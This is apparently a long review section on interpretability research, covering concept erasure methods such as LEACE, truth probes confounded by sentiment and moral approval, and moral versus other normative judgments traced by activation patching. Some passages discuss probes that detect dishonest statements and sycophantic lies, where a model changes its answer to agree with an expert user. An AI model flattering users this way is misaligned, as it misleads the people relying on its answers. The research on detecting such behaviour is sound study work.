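*Null It Out* (Ravfogel et al., 2020) introduced an early method called iterative nullspace projection. The researcher trains a linear classifier to predict sentiment, then removes the component of each activation that lies along the classifier's weights. A new classifier can often still predict sentiment from other directions, so the researcher repeats both steps until no new classifier beats chance.

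The method can remove many dimensions and still leave some of the targeted information. In an experiment on grammatical categories such as noun and verb, 20 rounds removed 360 of the 768 dimensions of BERT's activations, but a classifier could still predict the categories better than always guessing the same category. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports a similar problem when erasing information about whether an answer was correct. After 32 rounds, probes in five models still had AUROCs of 0.58 to 0.75, whereas a method that optimizes the projection directly brought them to about 0.5.

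*Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues, 2022) found that erasing gender did not require 35 rounds. Removing only the difference between the two class means worked about as well against linear classifiers and changed the rest of the space less.

Repeating the erasure is especially harmful when truth and sentiment are correlated. Suppose again that the activation is (t, 2s) and the correlation is 0.8, with s now +1 for positive sentiment and −1 for negative. A well-trained sentiment classifier uses the second number, so the first round leaves (t, 0). This is the ideal result, but t still predicts sentiment correctly for 90% of the statements, so the second round removes t as well and leaves nothing for a truth probe to detect.

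### LEACE

Least-squares concept erasure (LEACE) needs only one step. Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, proved that a linear classifier can learn nothing about a label exactly when every class has the same mean activation. LEACE makes the means equal while changing the activations as little as possible on average. Its formula is

r(x) = x − W⁻¹PW(x − μ),

where x is an activation and μ is the mean activation. The matrix W whitens the activations, which means that it rescales them so that they vary equally in every direction. P then picks out the component along the direction that covaries with the label, and W⁻¹ undoes the whitening. Subtracting the result removes that component from the original activation. If the activations don't vary in some directions, a pseudoinverse replaces W⁻¹.

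If both sentiment classes have the same mean activation, no linear classifier can predict sentiment with a lower average loss than a constant guess. This holds for any convex loss, such as the one used in logistic regression. With a convex loss, a linear classifier's average loss on a class is at least as high as its loss at the class's mean activation. When the two means are equal, the classifier therefore does no better than if it gave every text the output it gives at that mean.

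This guarantee holds only for the texts used to fit the eraser. On those texts, a newly trained linear probe for sentiment will have an AUROC of 0.5 by construction, which is not evidence that the eraser works on other texts. Fitting the eraser also requires many texts, because it misses more sentiment as the number of dimensions grows relative to the number of texts.

For a single two-way label, the formula simplifies to

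r(x) = x − c · [cᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ)] / [cᵀΣ⁻¹c],

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations and c lists the covariance of each number in the activation with the label.

### What LEACE does to correlated data

In the example, the covariances with sentiment are c = (0.8, 2). The second number is exactly 2s, so the fraction in the formula equals s. The erased activation is therefore

(t, 2s) − s(0.8, 2) = (t − 0.8s, 0).

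LEACE has removed the sentiment coordinate but has also subtracted sentiment from the truth coordinate. The table compares this with an eraser fitted on crossed data, where c is (0, 2) and the result is (t, 0).

| Statement | Original activation | Remaining score, eraser fitted at correlation 0.8 | Remaining score, eraser fitted on crossed data |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| True, positive | (1, 2) | +0.2 | +1 |
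| True, negative | (1, −2) | +1.8 | +1 |
| False, positive | (−1, 2) | −1.8 | −1 |
| False, negative | (−1, −2) | −0.2 | −1 |

The eraser fitted to the correlated data lowers the margin between a statement's score and the threshold from 1 to 0.2 on concordant items and raises it to 1.8 on discordant ones. Positive and negative statements both have an average score of 0, so a linear probe trained for sentiment on the whole set learns nothing. Among the true statements, however, positive ones score 0.2 and negative ones 1.8, so a probe could separate them perfectly.

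The small margin matters once the activations contain noise. If each number has independent Gaussian noise with a variance of 0.25, the truth coordinate alone would classify 97.7% of the statements correctly. After LEACE, a probe on what remains would classify only about 68% of the original mix correctly, since 90% of the statements are concordant. A researcher might conclude that the truth signal had mostly been sentiment, although the model represented truth just as clearly as before.

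On a test set of discordant items, the same probe would look almost perfect. Its score, t − 0.8s, rises as sentiment becomes more negative, which helps it classify unwelcome truths and flattering falsehoods. Researchers should therefore still report results for concordant and discordant items separately after erasure.

*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) derives a general form of this result. Let β be the share of true statements among positive ones minus the share among negative ones. In the example, β = 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. When the truth scores follow bell curves of equal width, erasing sentiment multiplies the separation by 1 − β on concordant pairs and by 1 + β on discordant ones.

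The effect also appeared in chest X-rays, where a collapsed lung was associated with a chest tube, a treatment for it (β = 0.77). Erasing the chest-tube concept with LEACE lowered the AUROC of a linear probe for a collapsed lung from 0.907 to 0.731, and treated cases became harder to detect than untreated ones. These were image models, but the argument does not depend on the kind of data.

At a correlation of 1, LEACE reduces every activation in the example to (0, 0). *The Identity Trap in EEG Foundation Models* (2026) describes the same problem in brain recordings. When a clinical label never varies within a person, erasing the person's identity also erases the label, so the loss of accuracy can't be interpreted.

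### Fitting the eraser on crossed data

Researchers can avoid these errors by fitting the eraser on data where truth and sentiment are crossed. They can then train the truth probe on a different dataset, because the fitted eraser needs no sentiment labels. If only correlated data are available, researchers can give the four combinations of truth and sentiment equal total weight. In the example, each discordant item would count nine times as much as a concordant one.

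Another option is to remove the sentiment differences among true statements and among false statements, instead of the overall difference. He and colleagues developed a version of LEACE that does this in one step. In the X-ray study, it kept the AUROC for a collapsed lung at 0.865. In the example with a correlation of 0.8, it leaves (t, 1.6t), which depends only on truth. Neither remedy works at a correlation of 1, because there are no discordant items.

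Even after a perfect erasure, truth will still predict sentiment wherever the two are correlated. With β at 0.8, truth alone predicts a statement's sentiment with an AUROC of 0.90. Researchers should check for leftover sentiment separately within the true statements and within the false ones, because if they check the whole correlated set, they may reject an eraser that worked.

Erasing sentiment also helps when the model's truth and sentiment directions overlap, a problem that crossing alone doesn't fix. Suppose the activation is (t + s, s). The difference in means on crossed data is (2, 0), and a statement's score along it is proportional to t + s, so true statements with negative sentiment score the same as false statements with positive sentiment. Cov(x, s) is (1, 1), so LEACE subtracts s(1, 1), which leaves (t, 0), and the score then depends only on t.

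The choice of linear eraser matters less than the data. In *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025) developed an eraser that keeps the covariance between the activations and a second label, such as truth. But they proved that a linear probe retrained without regularization makes identical predictions after any eraser that removes the same subspace. In the correlated example, their eraser would enlarge t − 0.8s without removing the sentiment from it. The choice of eraser matters more when the researcher reuses a probe trained before the erasure or lets the model continue with the altered activations.

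### Sentiment as a direction

Erasing sentiment with one projection makes sense only if models represent much of it along one direction. Tigges and colleagues found such a direction in a range of models in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (2023). In the published version, *Language Models Linearly Represent Sentiment* (2024), removing that direction reduced accuracy on film reviews from 100% to 62%, where chance was 50%.

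Removing the direction only at commas reduced accuracy to 82%. The models had apparently stored the sentiment of the preceding words at punctuation marks, which have no sentiment of their own. Truth probes often use the activation at a final full stop, so an eraser fitted on the activations of emotional words might miss the sentiment stored there.

More recent work suggests that one direction doesn't capture all the information about sentiment. *Usage-Modulated Sentiment Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that probes could still decode how a text used sentiment, including differences in tone, after removing the shared positive-negative direction. LEACE removes at most k − 1 directions for a label with k values, so a two-value label limits it to one. Emotion labels could therefore make the erasure more thorough. *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?* (2026), for example,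 extracts eight emotion directions from two small Qwen models.

The effect of erasure also depends on the layer. Billa used LEACE to remove a sentiment direction from each of BERT's 12 layers and measured how much this reduced the distance between the sentences in minimal pairs. The distance fell by 2.6% at layer 3, 3.2% at layer 6, 7.2% at layer 9 and 6.8% at layer 11. Energy-matched random erasures changed it by less than 1% on average. The sentiment direction therefore accounted for more of the difference between paired sentences in the later layers, but most of the difference remained after erasure.

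BERT is an old model that reads text in both directions, so its layers may not be a good guide to those of current chatbots. Venkatesh (2026), in *Negative Before Positive*, studied three chat models with 1 to 3 billion parameters. Each prompt had a good-news, bad-news and neutral version, such as acceptance into a PhD programme, rejection from it, or an email about it. Venkatesh copied activations from the good or bad version into the neutral one, layer by layer, and measured how much this changed the model's preference for words like "congratulations". Good news had its largest effect at 53–66% of the model's depth, and bad news at 14–27%.

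The early peak for bad news is less certain. Venkatesh defined the peak as the layer with the largest change in a score that bad news lowers. If the calculation kept the sign of the change, it would pick the layer where bad news lowered the score least, which could easily be an early one. Either way, researchers should fit a separate eraser for each layer they probe and not assume that a layer with little positive sentiment also has little negative sentiment.

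### What linear erasure leaves behind

Two groups can have the same mean but differ in other ways. If positive texts have values of +3 and −3 along some direction and negative texts have +1 and −1, both groups average 0. A linear classifier trained to separate them learns nothing, but squaring the values separates them perfectly.

Such traces can be strong in practice. In one study, He and colleagues used LEACE to erase attributes such as high cheekbones from four image models' representations of faces. On new images, linear probes for the erased attributes averaged AUROCs of 0.538 to 0.554, while small neural networks reached 0.863 to 0.903.

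LEACE removes only linear traces of sentiment. After erasure on crossed data, any linear truth probe has the same average score for positive and negative statements, so the remaining nonlinear traces can't raise one group's average above the other's. But the later layers of a language model are nonlinear and may still use those traces. A truth probe that still works after linear erasure therefore doesn't show that the model itself can judge truth without sentiment.

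Nonlinear erasers try to remove these traces too. In *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026) trained one neural network to compress each activation and another to reconstruct it from the compressed version plus the concept label. Training penalizes reconstruction errors and any statistical dependence between the compressed version and the label. The compressed version can therefore omit the concept, which the label supplies, but has to keep everything else. On short biographies, the method removed gender while preserving information about profession better than competing methods, including Obliviator, previously the strongest nonlinear eraser.

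Simai and colleagues proved that erasure removes all of the concept and nothing else if the reconstruction is perfect and the compressed version is independent of the label. However, the proof assumes the concept is independent of everything else in the activation. If sentiment correlates with truth, no eraser can remove all information about sentiment while keeping all information about truth. Nonlinear erasure therefore needs crossed data as much as LEACE does.

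Even then, a combination of truth and sentiment can remain in the activation. Suppose the activation is (t, 2s, ts), where the third number shows whether truth and sentiment match. On crossed data, this number is uncorrelated with sentiment, so LEACE leaves (t, 0, ts). The third number equals s for true statements and −s for false ones, so sentiment can still be read within each group.

This could mislead a truth probe trained only on positive statements, for which ts equals t. The probe would put weight on the third number, which reverses on negative statements. The polarity-sensitive direction reverses in a similar way on statements with "not". Training the probe on both positive and negative statements prevents this. Removing sentiment separately among true statements and among false statements would delete the third number.

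A moral statement is true when the act and the predicate are both positive or both negative, so its truth is the product of their moral values. If the statements cross good and bad acts with positive and negative predicates, a linear eraser can therefore remove act approval and predicate tone without removing a separate truth signal.

### Sentiment in reviews and moral approval

Most datasets with sentiment labels consist of reviews, where the label records whether the writer liked something. "A magnificent film about a massacre" is a positive review, but the massacre is terrible. An eraser fitted on reviews might remove the model's representation of the writer's enthusiasm and leave its representation of the massacre's moral value largely intact.

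Hendrycks and colleagues describe commonsense moral judgment as a harder form of sentiment prediction. In ordinary sentiment prediction, the model has to recognize a reaction expressed in the text, whereas in their moral task it has to predict how people would react to an act the text describes. A direction for expressed reactions may overlap with one for predicted reactions, but an experimenter can't assume they are the same.

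There is some behavioural evidence that sentiment and approval differ. In *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?*, positive emotions usually raised moral ratings and negative ones lowered them, but relief and remorse were exceptions. Without these two, the average effect on Llama-3.1-8B's ratings went from 0.92 to 1.24 for positive emotions and from −0.52 to −0.98 for negative ones. Remorse is unpleasant, but people may think better of someone who feels it.

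A researcher can easily check whether a sentiment eraser also removes approval. After fitting the eraser on reviews and applying it, the researcher can train a probe to distinguish approved from disapproved acts, using pleasant and unpleasant descriptions of both kinds. If this probe still works, the researcher has to erase approval separately, using labels that mark each act as approved or disapproved.

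Labels for general moral content would not be suitable here. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) trains probes to separate moral sentences from matched neutral ones, for instance on the topic of care and harm. Kind and cruel acts both count as moral content, so erasing the direction that separates them from neutral sentences would mainly remove the subject matter and could leave approval in place.

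### When the probe survives and when it collapses

If a truth probe is as accurate after sentiment erasure as after the control erasure, linearly encoded sentiment does not explain its accuracy. The probe may still be tracking endorsement, likelihood or another property that the eraser did not target. Its accuracy should also be similar in all four cells, since a high average can hide a remaining effect of sentiment.

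A collapse in probe accuracy after sentiment is erased has three possible explanations. The original probe may have detected only sentiment, the model may represent truth and sentiment along the same direction, or the eraser may have removed truth because the two were correlated in its data. Fitting the eraser on crossed data, where truth and sentiment are uncorrelated, rules out the last explanation. Researchers can distinguish the other two by training a truth probe on crossed data before erasing anything.

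| Truth probe trained on crossed data, before erasure | The same kind of probe, retrained after erasure | Likely explanation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Works | Works | The activations contain a truth signal apart from the erased sentiment. |
| Works | Fails | Truth and sentiment share a direction. |
| Fails | Fails | The original probe detected sentiment or another correlated property. |

The middle row shows the expected result if Lu and colleagues are right that "good" and "true" share one axis. If truth and sentiment contribute equally to a single number, t + s, a probe on crossed data has an AUROC of 0.875 for truth before erasure. LEACE then removes the only number that carries either property, and the AUROC falls to 0.5. An intermediate result would suggest that the directions partly overlap, or that noise obscures the rest of the truth signal.

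### An experiment on moral truth

No published study appears to have erased sentiment or approval from a language model's activations and then probed for the truth of moral statements. In the closest experiment, Cho and colleagues removed a morality direction, which changed the models' judgments of grammar and economic value. This shows that moral value influenced those judgments, but not how much information about moral truth remains after approval is erased.

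An experiment could use the sixteen-cell moral dataset from the discussion of negation, in which truth is uncorrelated with approval of the act, the tone of the description and the tone of the predicate. LEACE can remove the latter three at once, because its formula works with several labels.

The eraser needs the most data, so a researcher might use 2,000 acts to fit it, 200 others to train the truth probe, and another 200 to test the probe. The researcher would also erase each property alone to see which one the probe depends on, and compare the results with those from an energy-matched random erasure and from erasing past tense.

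For comparison, the researcher could apply the same eraser, then train and test a probe on true and false factual claims about admired and notorious people. If the factual probe stayed accurate while the moral one did not, moral truth would seem to depend on approval or tone in a way that factual truth does not. If both probes lost accuracy with this eraser but not with the control erasures, this would support the idea of a shared axis.

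To find out whether the model uses information about approval when it answers moral questions, the researcher has to erase that information from every layer while the model runs. If it is erased at only one layer, later layers may recover it from earlier tokens. Belrose and colleagues fitted the erasers in order, starting from the first layer, so that each one accounted for the changes made by those before it. When they removed grammatical categories from LLaMA-7B in this way, its prediction loss rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte, while random erasure left it at 0.69. Approval is a much narrower property, but the researcher would still need to check that the model could answer ordinary questions after the erasure.

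This experiment can't remove public endorsement of the moral statements, because an eraser fitted to endorsement would also be fitted to the truth label. The probe would then fail regardless of what the model represents.

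## One probe for facts and for right and wrong

If a model has a general representation of truth, a probe trained only on factual statements should also work on moral ones. Factual labels come from evidence rather than approval, so such a probe is less likely to have learned approval from its training data. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel, Kriegeskorte and Hase tested this kind of transfer, mainly in Llama 3.3 70B. They argue that models' truth directions range from those that work on all subjects to those that work on only one.

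### Five types of "truth"

| Type | Example labelled true | Example labelled false |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Definitional | A triangle has three sides. | A triangle has four sides. |
| Empirical | Humans have 23 pairs of chromosomes. | Humans have 24 pairs of chromosomes. |
| Logical | 99 < 100 | 99 < 90 |
| Fictional | Captain America's real name is Steve Rogers. | Captain America's real name is Tony Stark. |
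| Ethical | I told the jury the correct information. | I broke into a building. |

For each of the first four types, Google's Gemini 3 Pro wrote about 600 true claims and a false version of each. Some false versions add "not", while others change a number or a name. The ethical set has about 4,000 items from the ETHICS benchmark, each under 100 characters.

For the first four types, the user's message was "Please tell me a fact", and the researchers inserted the claim as the model's reply. Only a true claim does what the user asked, so these types don't separate truth from compliance. The probes were logistic regressions on activations from layer 33 of 80, averaged over the reply. The researchers chose this layer and this kind of probe because they transferred best between the types, so the transfer results may be slightly optimistic.

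### Where the probes transfer and where they fail

Each probe had an AUROC above 0.95 on its own type and transferred well to the other four types. The definitional probe, for example, scored 0.99 on empirical claims.

Shared wording could produce some of the transfer between facts and ethics, so testing that transfer requires a control classifier trained only on words. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) used this control in an earlier factual case. It trained a classifier on the words of statements about cities and their negations, then tested it on negated statements about Spanish words. The classifier's accuracy was at chance (0.50), whereas Marks and Tegmark's probes had accuracies of 0.96 and 0.99, so shared wording did not produce the transfer in that case.

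The probes had AUROCs of only about 0.55 on two other sets. One contains about 600 true and false statements that follow the instruction "Pretend you're a dishonest person making statements about the world." Because the user expects falsehoods after this instruction, the researchers count a true statement as a lie and a false one as honest.

A probe that tracked only literal truth would have an AUROC near 0 on this set, and a probe that tracked only the user's expectation would have one near 1. The earlier formula for a probe's score applies here, with the user's expectation in place of approval:

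αt + βe + noise,

where t again marks truth, and e is +1 if the user expects the reply and −1 otherwise. In the ordinary sets e equals t, so the score is (α + β)t plus noise. After the dishonest instruction e equals −t, so the score is (β − α)e plus noise. A result near 0.5 suggests that the probes respond to truth and expectation about equally, unless the instruction weakened both signals.

The reverse transfer makes it less likely that the instruction removed the truth signal. A probe trained on the dishonest set had an AUROC of about 0.28 on the five ordinary types. It tended to rank ordinary falsehoods above truths, so it had apparently learned, in part, to detect literal falsehood.

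The other difficult set consists of sycophantic lies. The researchers first asked the model science and mathematics questions, then repeated them with the user presented as an expert, such as a Stanford physics professor, who favoured a particular answer. Llama changed its answer to match the user's 8.5% of the time. Each of these cases has a control in which the same expert favours the model's original answer and the model keeps it. Because the model agrees with the user in both, a probe that tracks only agreement scores at chance.

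When the researchers trained one probe on all the sets together, it performed well on each. They conclude that a general truth direction exists and that probes trained on one type merely fail to find it. But this direction can't represent literal truth alone, because it ranks true claims above false ones in the ordinary sets and below them in the dishonest set. In the formula, β has to be larger than α. "Honest in this context" better describes what the direction tracks.

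### Does sycophancy have its own truth signal?

Pandey (2026), in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, argues that sycophancy and ordinary falsehood have more in common than these results suggest. Probes trained on sycophancy prompts separated true from false statements with AUROCs of 0.83 to 0.85 in three models, but only 0.61 in a fourth. Pandey attributes the earlier failure to probes that had also learned features specific to each task.

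The two experiments also measure different things. Pandey compared prompts in which the user's belief was wrong with prompts in which it was right, using the activation from before the model replied. That probe therefore learns whether the user is wrong, which is close to learning whether a statement is false. The spectrum study used activations from the model's reply, after it had given in or kept its answer. A model could represent the user's mistake in the usual way but its own sycophantic reply differently.

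Post-training may contribute to that difference. In the base version of Llama 70B, probes for the other truth types had an AUROC of 0.74 on sycophantic lies, compared with 0.62 in the chat version. In Llama 8B, the figures were 0.74 and 0.59. Two Qwen models showed a similar difference, but only with a more strongly regularized probe.

The researchers suggest that this change may help explain why chat models are more sycophantic. However, Pandey found that training Mistral 7B to correct mistaken users reduced its sycophancy from 28% to 2% but barely changed the AUROC for transfer from sycophancy to false statements, which went from 0.844 to 0.836. This shows that a model can become much less sycophantic without a closer match between its signals for sycophancy and false statements. It doesn't rule out a change in how the model represents its own reply, because Pandey's probes detect the user's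 error.

### Comparing probes by their scores

The ordinary cosine between two probes was a poor guide to whether one would work on the other's data. It explained 56% of the variation in AUROC across pairs of sets (R² = 0.56). A version weighted by covariance explained 98%. For probe directions a and b, it is

aᵀΣb / √(aᵀΣa × bᵀΣb),

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations in the test set. This is the same as the correlation between the two probes' scores on that set.

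The two measures can disagree because probes that point in different directions still give similar scores if the activations vary mainly along a few directions. In this study, most of the variation in Llama's 8,192 dimensions lies in fewer than 200 of them, which also explains why positions along the value and truth axes agreed so closely.

Ying and colleagues later explained why the relationship is almost a straight line. In terms of the distance d from the earlier formula, AUROC = Φ(d / √2), the weighted cosine is close to d / √(4 + d²) when the target data are easy to separate. Both curves flatten as d grows, and the flattening nearly cancels, which gives roughly

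AUROC = 0.5 + 0.56 × weighted cosine.

A distance of 1, for instance, gives a weighted cosine of 0.45 and an AUROC of 0.76, and the straight line predicts 0.75.

The rule also held for probes that classified people's gender and for ordinary language tasks, with an R² above 0.93 in every condition, though it was less accurate for difference-in-means probes (0.79). It therefore describes linear classifiers in general and is not evidence about truth in particular. It also can't be used to predict transfer to questions without known answers, because one of the two probes has to be trained on labelled data from the target set.

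A high weighted cosine between a factual probe and an ethical probe does not show what they share. If every true item in the ethical set is also an approved one, the scores of a truth probe and an approval probe will be highly correlated on that set.

### Directions that only some types share

To test which types share directions, the researchers used LEACE, the linear eraser from the previous section, to remove the information that separated true from false in one type, then retrained the probes. Probes for the other types still classified their own data perfectly, so none depended entirely on the erased direction. But some no longer transferred to types they had previously classified well.

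The researchers fitted a model of overlapping directions to these results. It assigned the most capacity to directions shared by three to six sets, including one shared by the ethical, definitional and logical sets. The fitting method is somewhat biased towards shared directions, because it penalizes total capacity and one direction shared by several sets incurs a smaller penalty than a separate one for each pair. Still, a single universal direction would not explain why erasing one type damaged some transfers but not others.

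In a second procedure, the researchers looked for general directions and for directions specific to one set. They trained a probe on all the sets, removed its direction, and repeated this to obtain five general directions at right angles to one another. The first had an accuracy of 0.85 on logical claims and 1.00 on a set about concealed insider trading. After removing about 20 directions shared by all or several sets, they still found directions that worked well on one set and were near chance on the others.

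These last directions may represent a kind of truth specific to one subject, or they may reflect how the examples in one dataset were written. Gemini's false claims and the ETHICS annotators' descriptions of wrong acts could each have phrasing that appears nowhere else. A second dataset of the same type, from another source, would help distinguish the two explanations.

### Steering with general and specific directions

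The researchers used 1,024 factual questions to test whether these directions affect Llama 8B's answers. They paired each correct answer with a wrong one of the same kind, such as another person's name, and measured how steering changed the difference between the two answers' log probabilities.

Directions specific to one type or dataset raised this difference by an average of 0.05, which increases the odds of the correct answer over the wrong one by about 5%. The general direction lowered it by 0.07, reducing the odds by about 7%. When the model was already most confident of the correct answer, the specific directions raised the difference by about 0.10 and the general direction lowered it by about 0.11. The specific directions worked mainly by making the wrong answer less likely, while the general direction made both answers more likely but raised the probability of the wrong one more.

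One possible explanation is that the general direction combines several specific directions and the model uses only the specific ones. The general direction would then help detect lies but not correct them. Another is that the general direction includes variation related to sycophancy, which does not help with factual questions. The direction specific to sycophancy reduced the odds even more than the general one did.

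By Herrmann and Levinstein's standards, the general direction does well on uniformity, but there is little evidence that the model uses it. The experiment also didn't include moral questions, so it doesn't show whether the model uses any shared direction to judge right and wrong.

### What the ethical labels record

The study describes its ethical truths as behaviours that people generally recognize as ethical. One example is "I told the jury the correct information". This sentence reports what somebody did rather than making a claim about morality, and the label "true" means that the act is acceptable, not that the report is accurate.

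In the ethical set, however, the model did see a moral claim. The user's message described an act, and the model's reply was "This is wrong" or "This is not wrong". The probe used the activations from that reply. The study does not specify how the researchers matched replies with acts, and the meaning of the transfer depends on this. The table gives the AUROC that two ideal probes would have under three possible ways of matching them.

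| Reply after each act | What "true" marks | Probe for the truth of the reply | Probe for approval of the act |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always "This is not wrong" | An accepted act | 1 | 1 |
| Always the benchmark's verdict | An accepted act | 0.5 | 1 |
| The correct verdict half the time, the incorrect one otherwise | A correct verdict | 1 | 0.5 |

If the probes transfer well from facts to ethics under the first arrangement, we couldn't tell whether they detect truth or approval. Under the second, every reply is correct, so good transfer would be evidence that the factual probes detect approval. The third is a crossed design, so good transfer would be evidence against approval of the act as the explanation. The description of ethical truths as behaviours fits the first two arrangements better, but the study's aim of collecting true and false statements fits the third.

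The labels depend on what the ETHICS annotators accepted. Hendrycks and colleagues asked workers to write one short scenario in which the narrator does something clearly wrong and another in which the narrator does not. Five other workers relabelled each scenario, and it stayed in the benchmark only if at least four agreed. The workers came from the United States, Canada and Britain. A majority vote of annotators in India matched 93.9% of the labels, and the researchers suspect that many of the differences came from idioms and misunderstandings.

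"Not clearly wrong" covers ordinary acts, such as buying bread, as well as admirable ones. A probe could therefore separate many of the items by detecting whether an act is normal, without representing whether it is right. Individual words also partly predict the labels. A classifier that averaged word vectors was 62.9% accurate on the benchmark's commonsense scenarios, which include longer stories, compared with 50% for guessing.

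Some evidence suggests that representations of falsehood overlap with those of negative evaluation. Pandey analyzed Llama 3.1 8B with a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations into many narrower features. Of the 100 features that best distinguished true from false statements, 32 were also among the top 100 for distinguishing positive from negative film reviews. The overlap expected by chance is about 0.15 features. A factual probe may therefore transfer to ethics partly through a general signal for "good" or "bad".

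A model could learn a single direction for factual truth and moral acceptability from its training text. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) showed that a very small model can develop a truth direction when true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near false ones. The same process could make that direction cover moral statements too, if texts with accurate facts also tend to express widely accepted moral views.

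### Items that would separate truth, acceptability and normality

The shared direction could represent whether a statement is true, whether an act is acceptable, or whether an act is normal. To separate the first two, a dataset needs accepted acts followed by "This is wrong" and rejected acts followed by "This is not wrong", as in the crossed moral dataset described earlier. To separate acceptability from normality, it needs good acts that are unusual and bad acts that are common.

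The table gives the probability that each ideal probe ranks a true item above a false one with the same reply. Because the replies match, the words "wrong" and "not" can't explain a difference in the two items' scores.

| True item | False item | Truth | Acceptability | Normality |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Holding a door for a neighbour is not wrong. | Slamming a door on a neighbour's hand is not wrong. | 1 | 1 | 1 |
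| Slamming a door on a neighbour's hand is wrong. | Holding a door for a neighbour is wrong. | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Giving one's lottery winnings to a hospice is not wrong. | Reading messages while driving is not wrong. | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Reading messages while driving is wrong. | Giving one's lottery winnings to a hospice is wrong. | 1 | 0 | 1 |

If every reply in the original items was "This is not wrong", those items resemble the first row, where all three readings predict success. But each reading predicts a different pattern across the four rows. A probe that mixes the signals would give intermediate results, and the researcher could estimate each signal's contribution from the average scores, as with truth and approval in the earlier test set.

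A researcher can run this test with only the original probes. The probe trained on facts should stay fixed, because retraining it on the new moral items would show only that the activations contain the information somewhere. The reverse test, which applies an ethical probe to factual statements, is also useful. If the ethical probe tracks acceptability, it should rank "Florence Nightingale nursed soldiers in the Korean War" above "Jack the Ripper murdered women in London", although only the second is true.

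Even a probe that scores 1 in every row might be detecting the reply a user would expect, such as that slamming a door on someone's hand is wrong. The results on the dishonest set suggest that the factual probes respond to such expectations, so the researcher should repeat the moral items after instructing the model to give dishonest verdicts. This would reverse the ranking given by a probe for the expected reply but not the ranking given by a probe for truth. It would not separate truth from public endorsement, because the two would still coincide.

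Steering can also test whether a direction learned from factual statements represents truth or acceptability. A researcher could push a model's activations towards "true" along that direction while the model labels moral statements TRUE or FALSE. If the direction represents truth, the push should make TRUE more likely for every statement, including "Holding a door for a neighbour is wrong". If it represents acceptability, the push should make TRUE more likely for statements that call an act "not wrong" but less likely for those that call it "wrong".

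Even if acceptability turned out to be the better explanation, the direction might not be specifically moral. Liga and Yu (2026), in *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, report that the attention heads that change moral verdicts also contribute to the other kinds of normative judgment they tested.

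## Moral judgments beside judgments of manners, prudence and taste

A model component that changes moral verdicts may not be specific to morality, because rude, reckless and clumsy acts are also bad. Liga, Yu and Magnini tested this with prompts such as "Stealing medicine for a dying child is morally", which a model might continue with "justified" or "wrong". The prompt concerns a moral matter, calls for a judgment of someone's conduct and contains the word "morally". A component that changes the answer could be responding to any of these.

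Most earlier studies can't separate these explanations because they compared moral prompts only with neutral ones. Of the studies that Liga and colleagues cite, only *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) also compares moral content with another kind of norm, namely social norms.

### Moral, normative and descriptive pairs

The experiment uses minimal pairs. Each consists of a better and a worse phrase that differ by only one to three tokens.

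| Kind of pair | Better version | Change in the worse version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Moral | Comforting a crying child at the playground | "Comforting" becomes "Mocking" |
| Normative (prudence) | Inspecting the tent before the first camping trip | "Inspecting" becomes "Forgetting" |
| Normative (manners) | Greeting the host when you arrive at a party | "Greeting" becomes "Avoiding" |
| Normative (taste) | Trimming the hedges in front of a historic mansion | "Trimming" becomes "Hacking" |
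| Normative (evidence) | Verifying a surprising statistic before citing it | "Verifying" becomes "Trusting" |
| Descriptive | The harvest after a season of steady rain | "steady rain" becomes "severe drought" |

The model receives each phrase twice, once followed by "is morally" and once by "is" alone. Each prompt begins with two fixed sentences, one calling a sunny beach day good and the other calling a flat tyre bad, because without them the model rarely continues with an evaluative word. A phrase's score is the total probability of 14 positive next words, such as "acceptable" and "good", minus the total for 14 negative ones, such as "wrong" and "bad". The model's preference on a pair is the score of the better version minus the score of the worse one.

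The three explanations predict different results:

| The component responds to | Moral pairs | Other normative pairs | Descriptive pairs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Moral content | Large effect with or without "morally" | Small effect | Small effect |
| Any judgment of conduct | Large effect with or without "morally" | Large effect with or without "morally" | Small effect |
| The word "morally" | Large effect only with the word | Large effect only with the word | Large effect only with the word |

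Five annotators rated 242 pairs without knowing which kind each was meant to be. They chose the better version, said whether the pair involved judging anyone's conduct, and rated from 0 to 3 how much the difference depended on each standard. Liga and colleagues kept a pair only if at least four annotators chose the intended better version, at least four saw the intended kind of standard, and the moral rating fell within further limits. This left 227 pairs, of which 80 were moral, 107 were normative in another way and 40 were descriptive. The mean moral rating was 2.8 for the moral pairs and 0.2 for the other normative pairs, so the annotators clearly saw the intended contrast.

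Before running any model on these pairs, Liga and colleagues wrote down their main predictions and how they would interpret each outcome. The main measure is a ratio that equals 1 when a set of components matters equally for moral and other normative pairs. A confidence interval entirely above 1.5 would count as a strong moral preference, and one entirely between 0.8 and 1.25 would count as no meaningful specificity. The tests that remove components or steer the model were exploratory additions, so they deserve somewhat less weight.

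### Activation patching

To measure how much each attention head matters, Liga and colleagues used activation patching. They ran the model on the worse version of a pair but replaced one head's output with the output it had produced on the better version. If this raises the score of "Mocking a crying child", the head carries some of the difference between mocking and comforting. The effect of head h is

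e(h) = score of the worse version with h copied from the better version − score of the worse version.

The two versions have the same number of tokens, so every position in one has a counterpart in the other.

Comparing these effects directly would be misleading. In a first search, with 73 other moral pairs and 32 descriptive ones, at least 86% of the heads in each base model had a larger effect on the moral pairs, but it is implausible that nearly every head specializes in morality. In Llama-3.2-1B, the absolute effects of all heads added up to about 3.5 on the average moral pair and 1.6 on the average descriptive pair. A head responsible for a tenth of the total on both would have had effects of 0.35 and 0.16, and would have seemed to specialize in morality despite contributing the same share to each.

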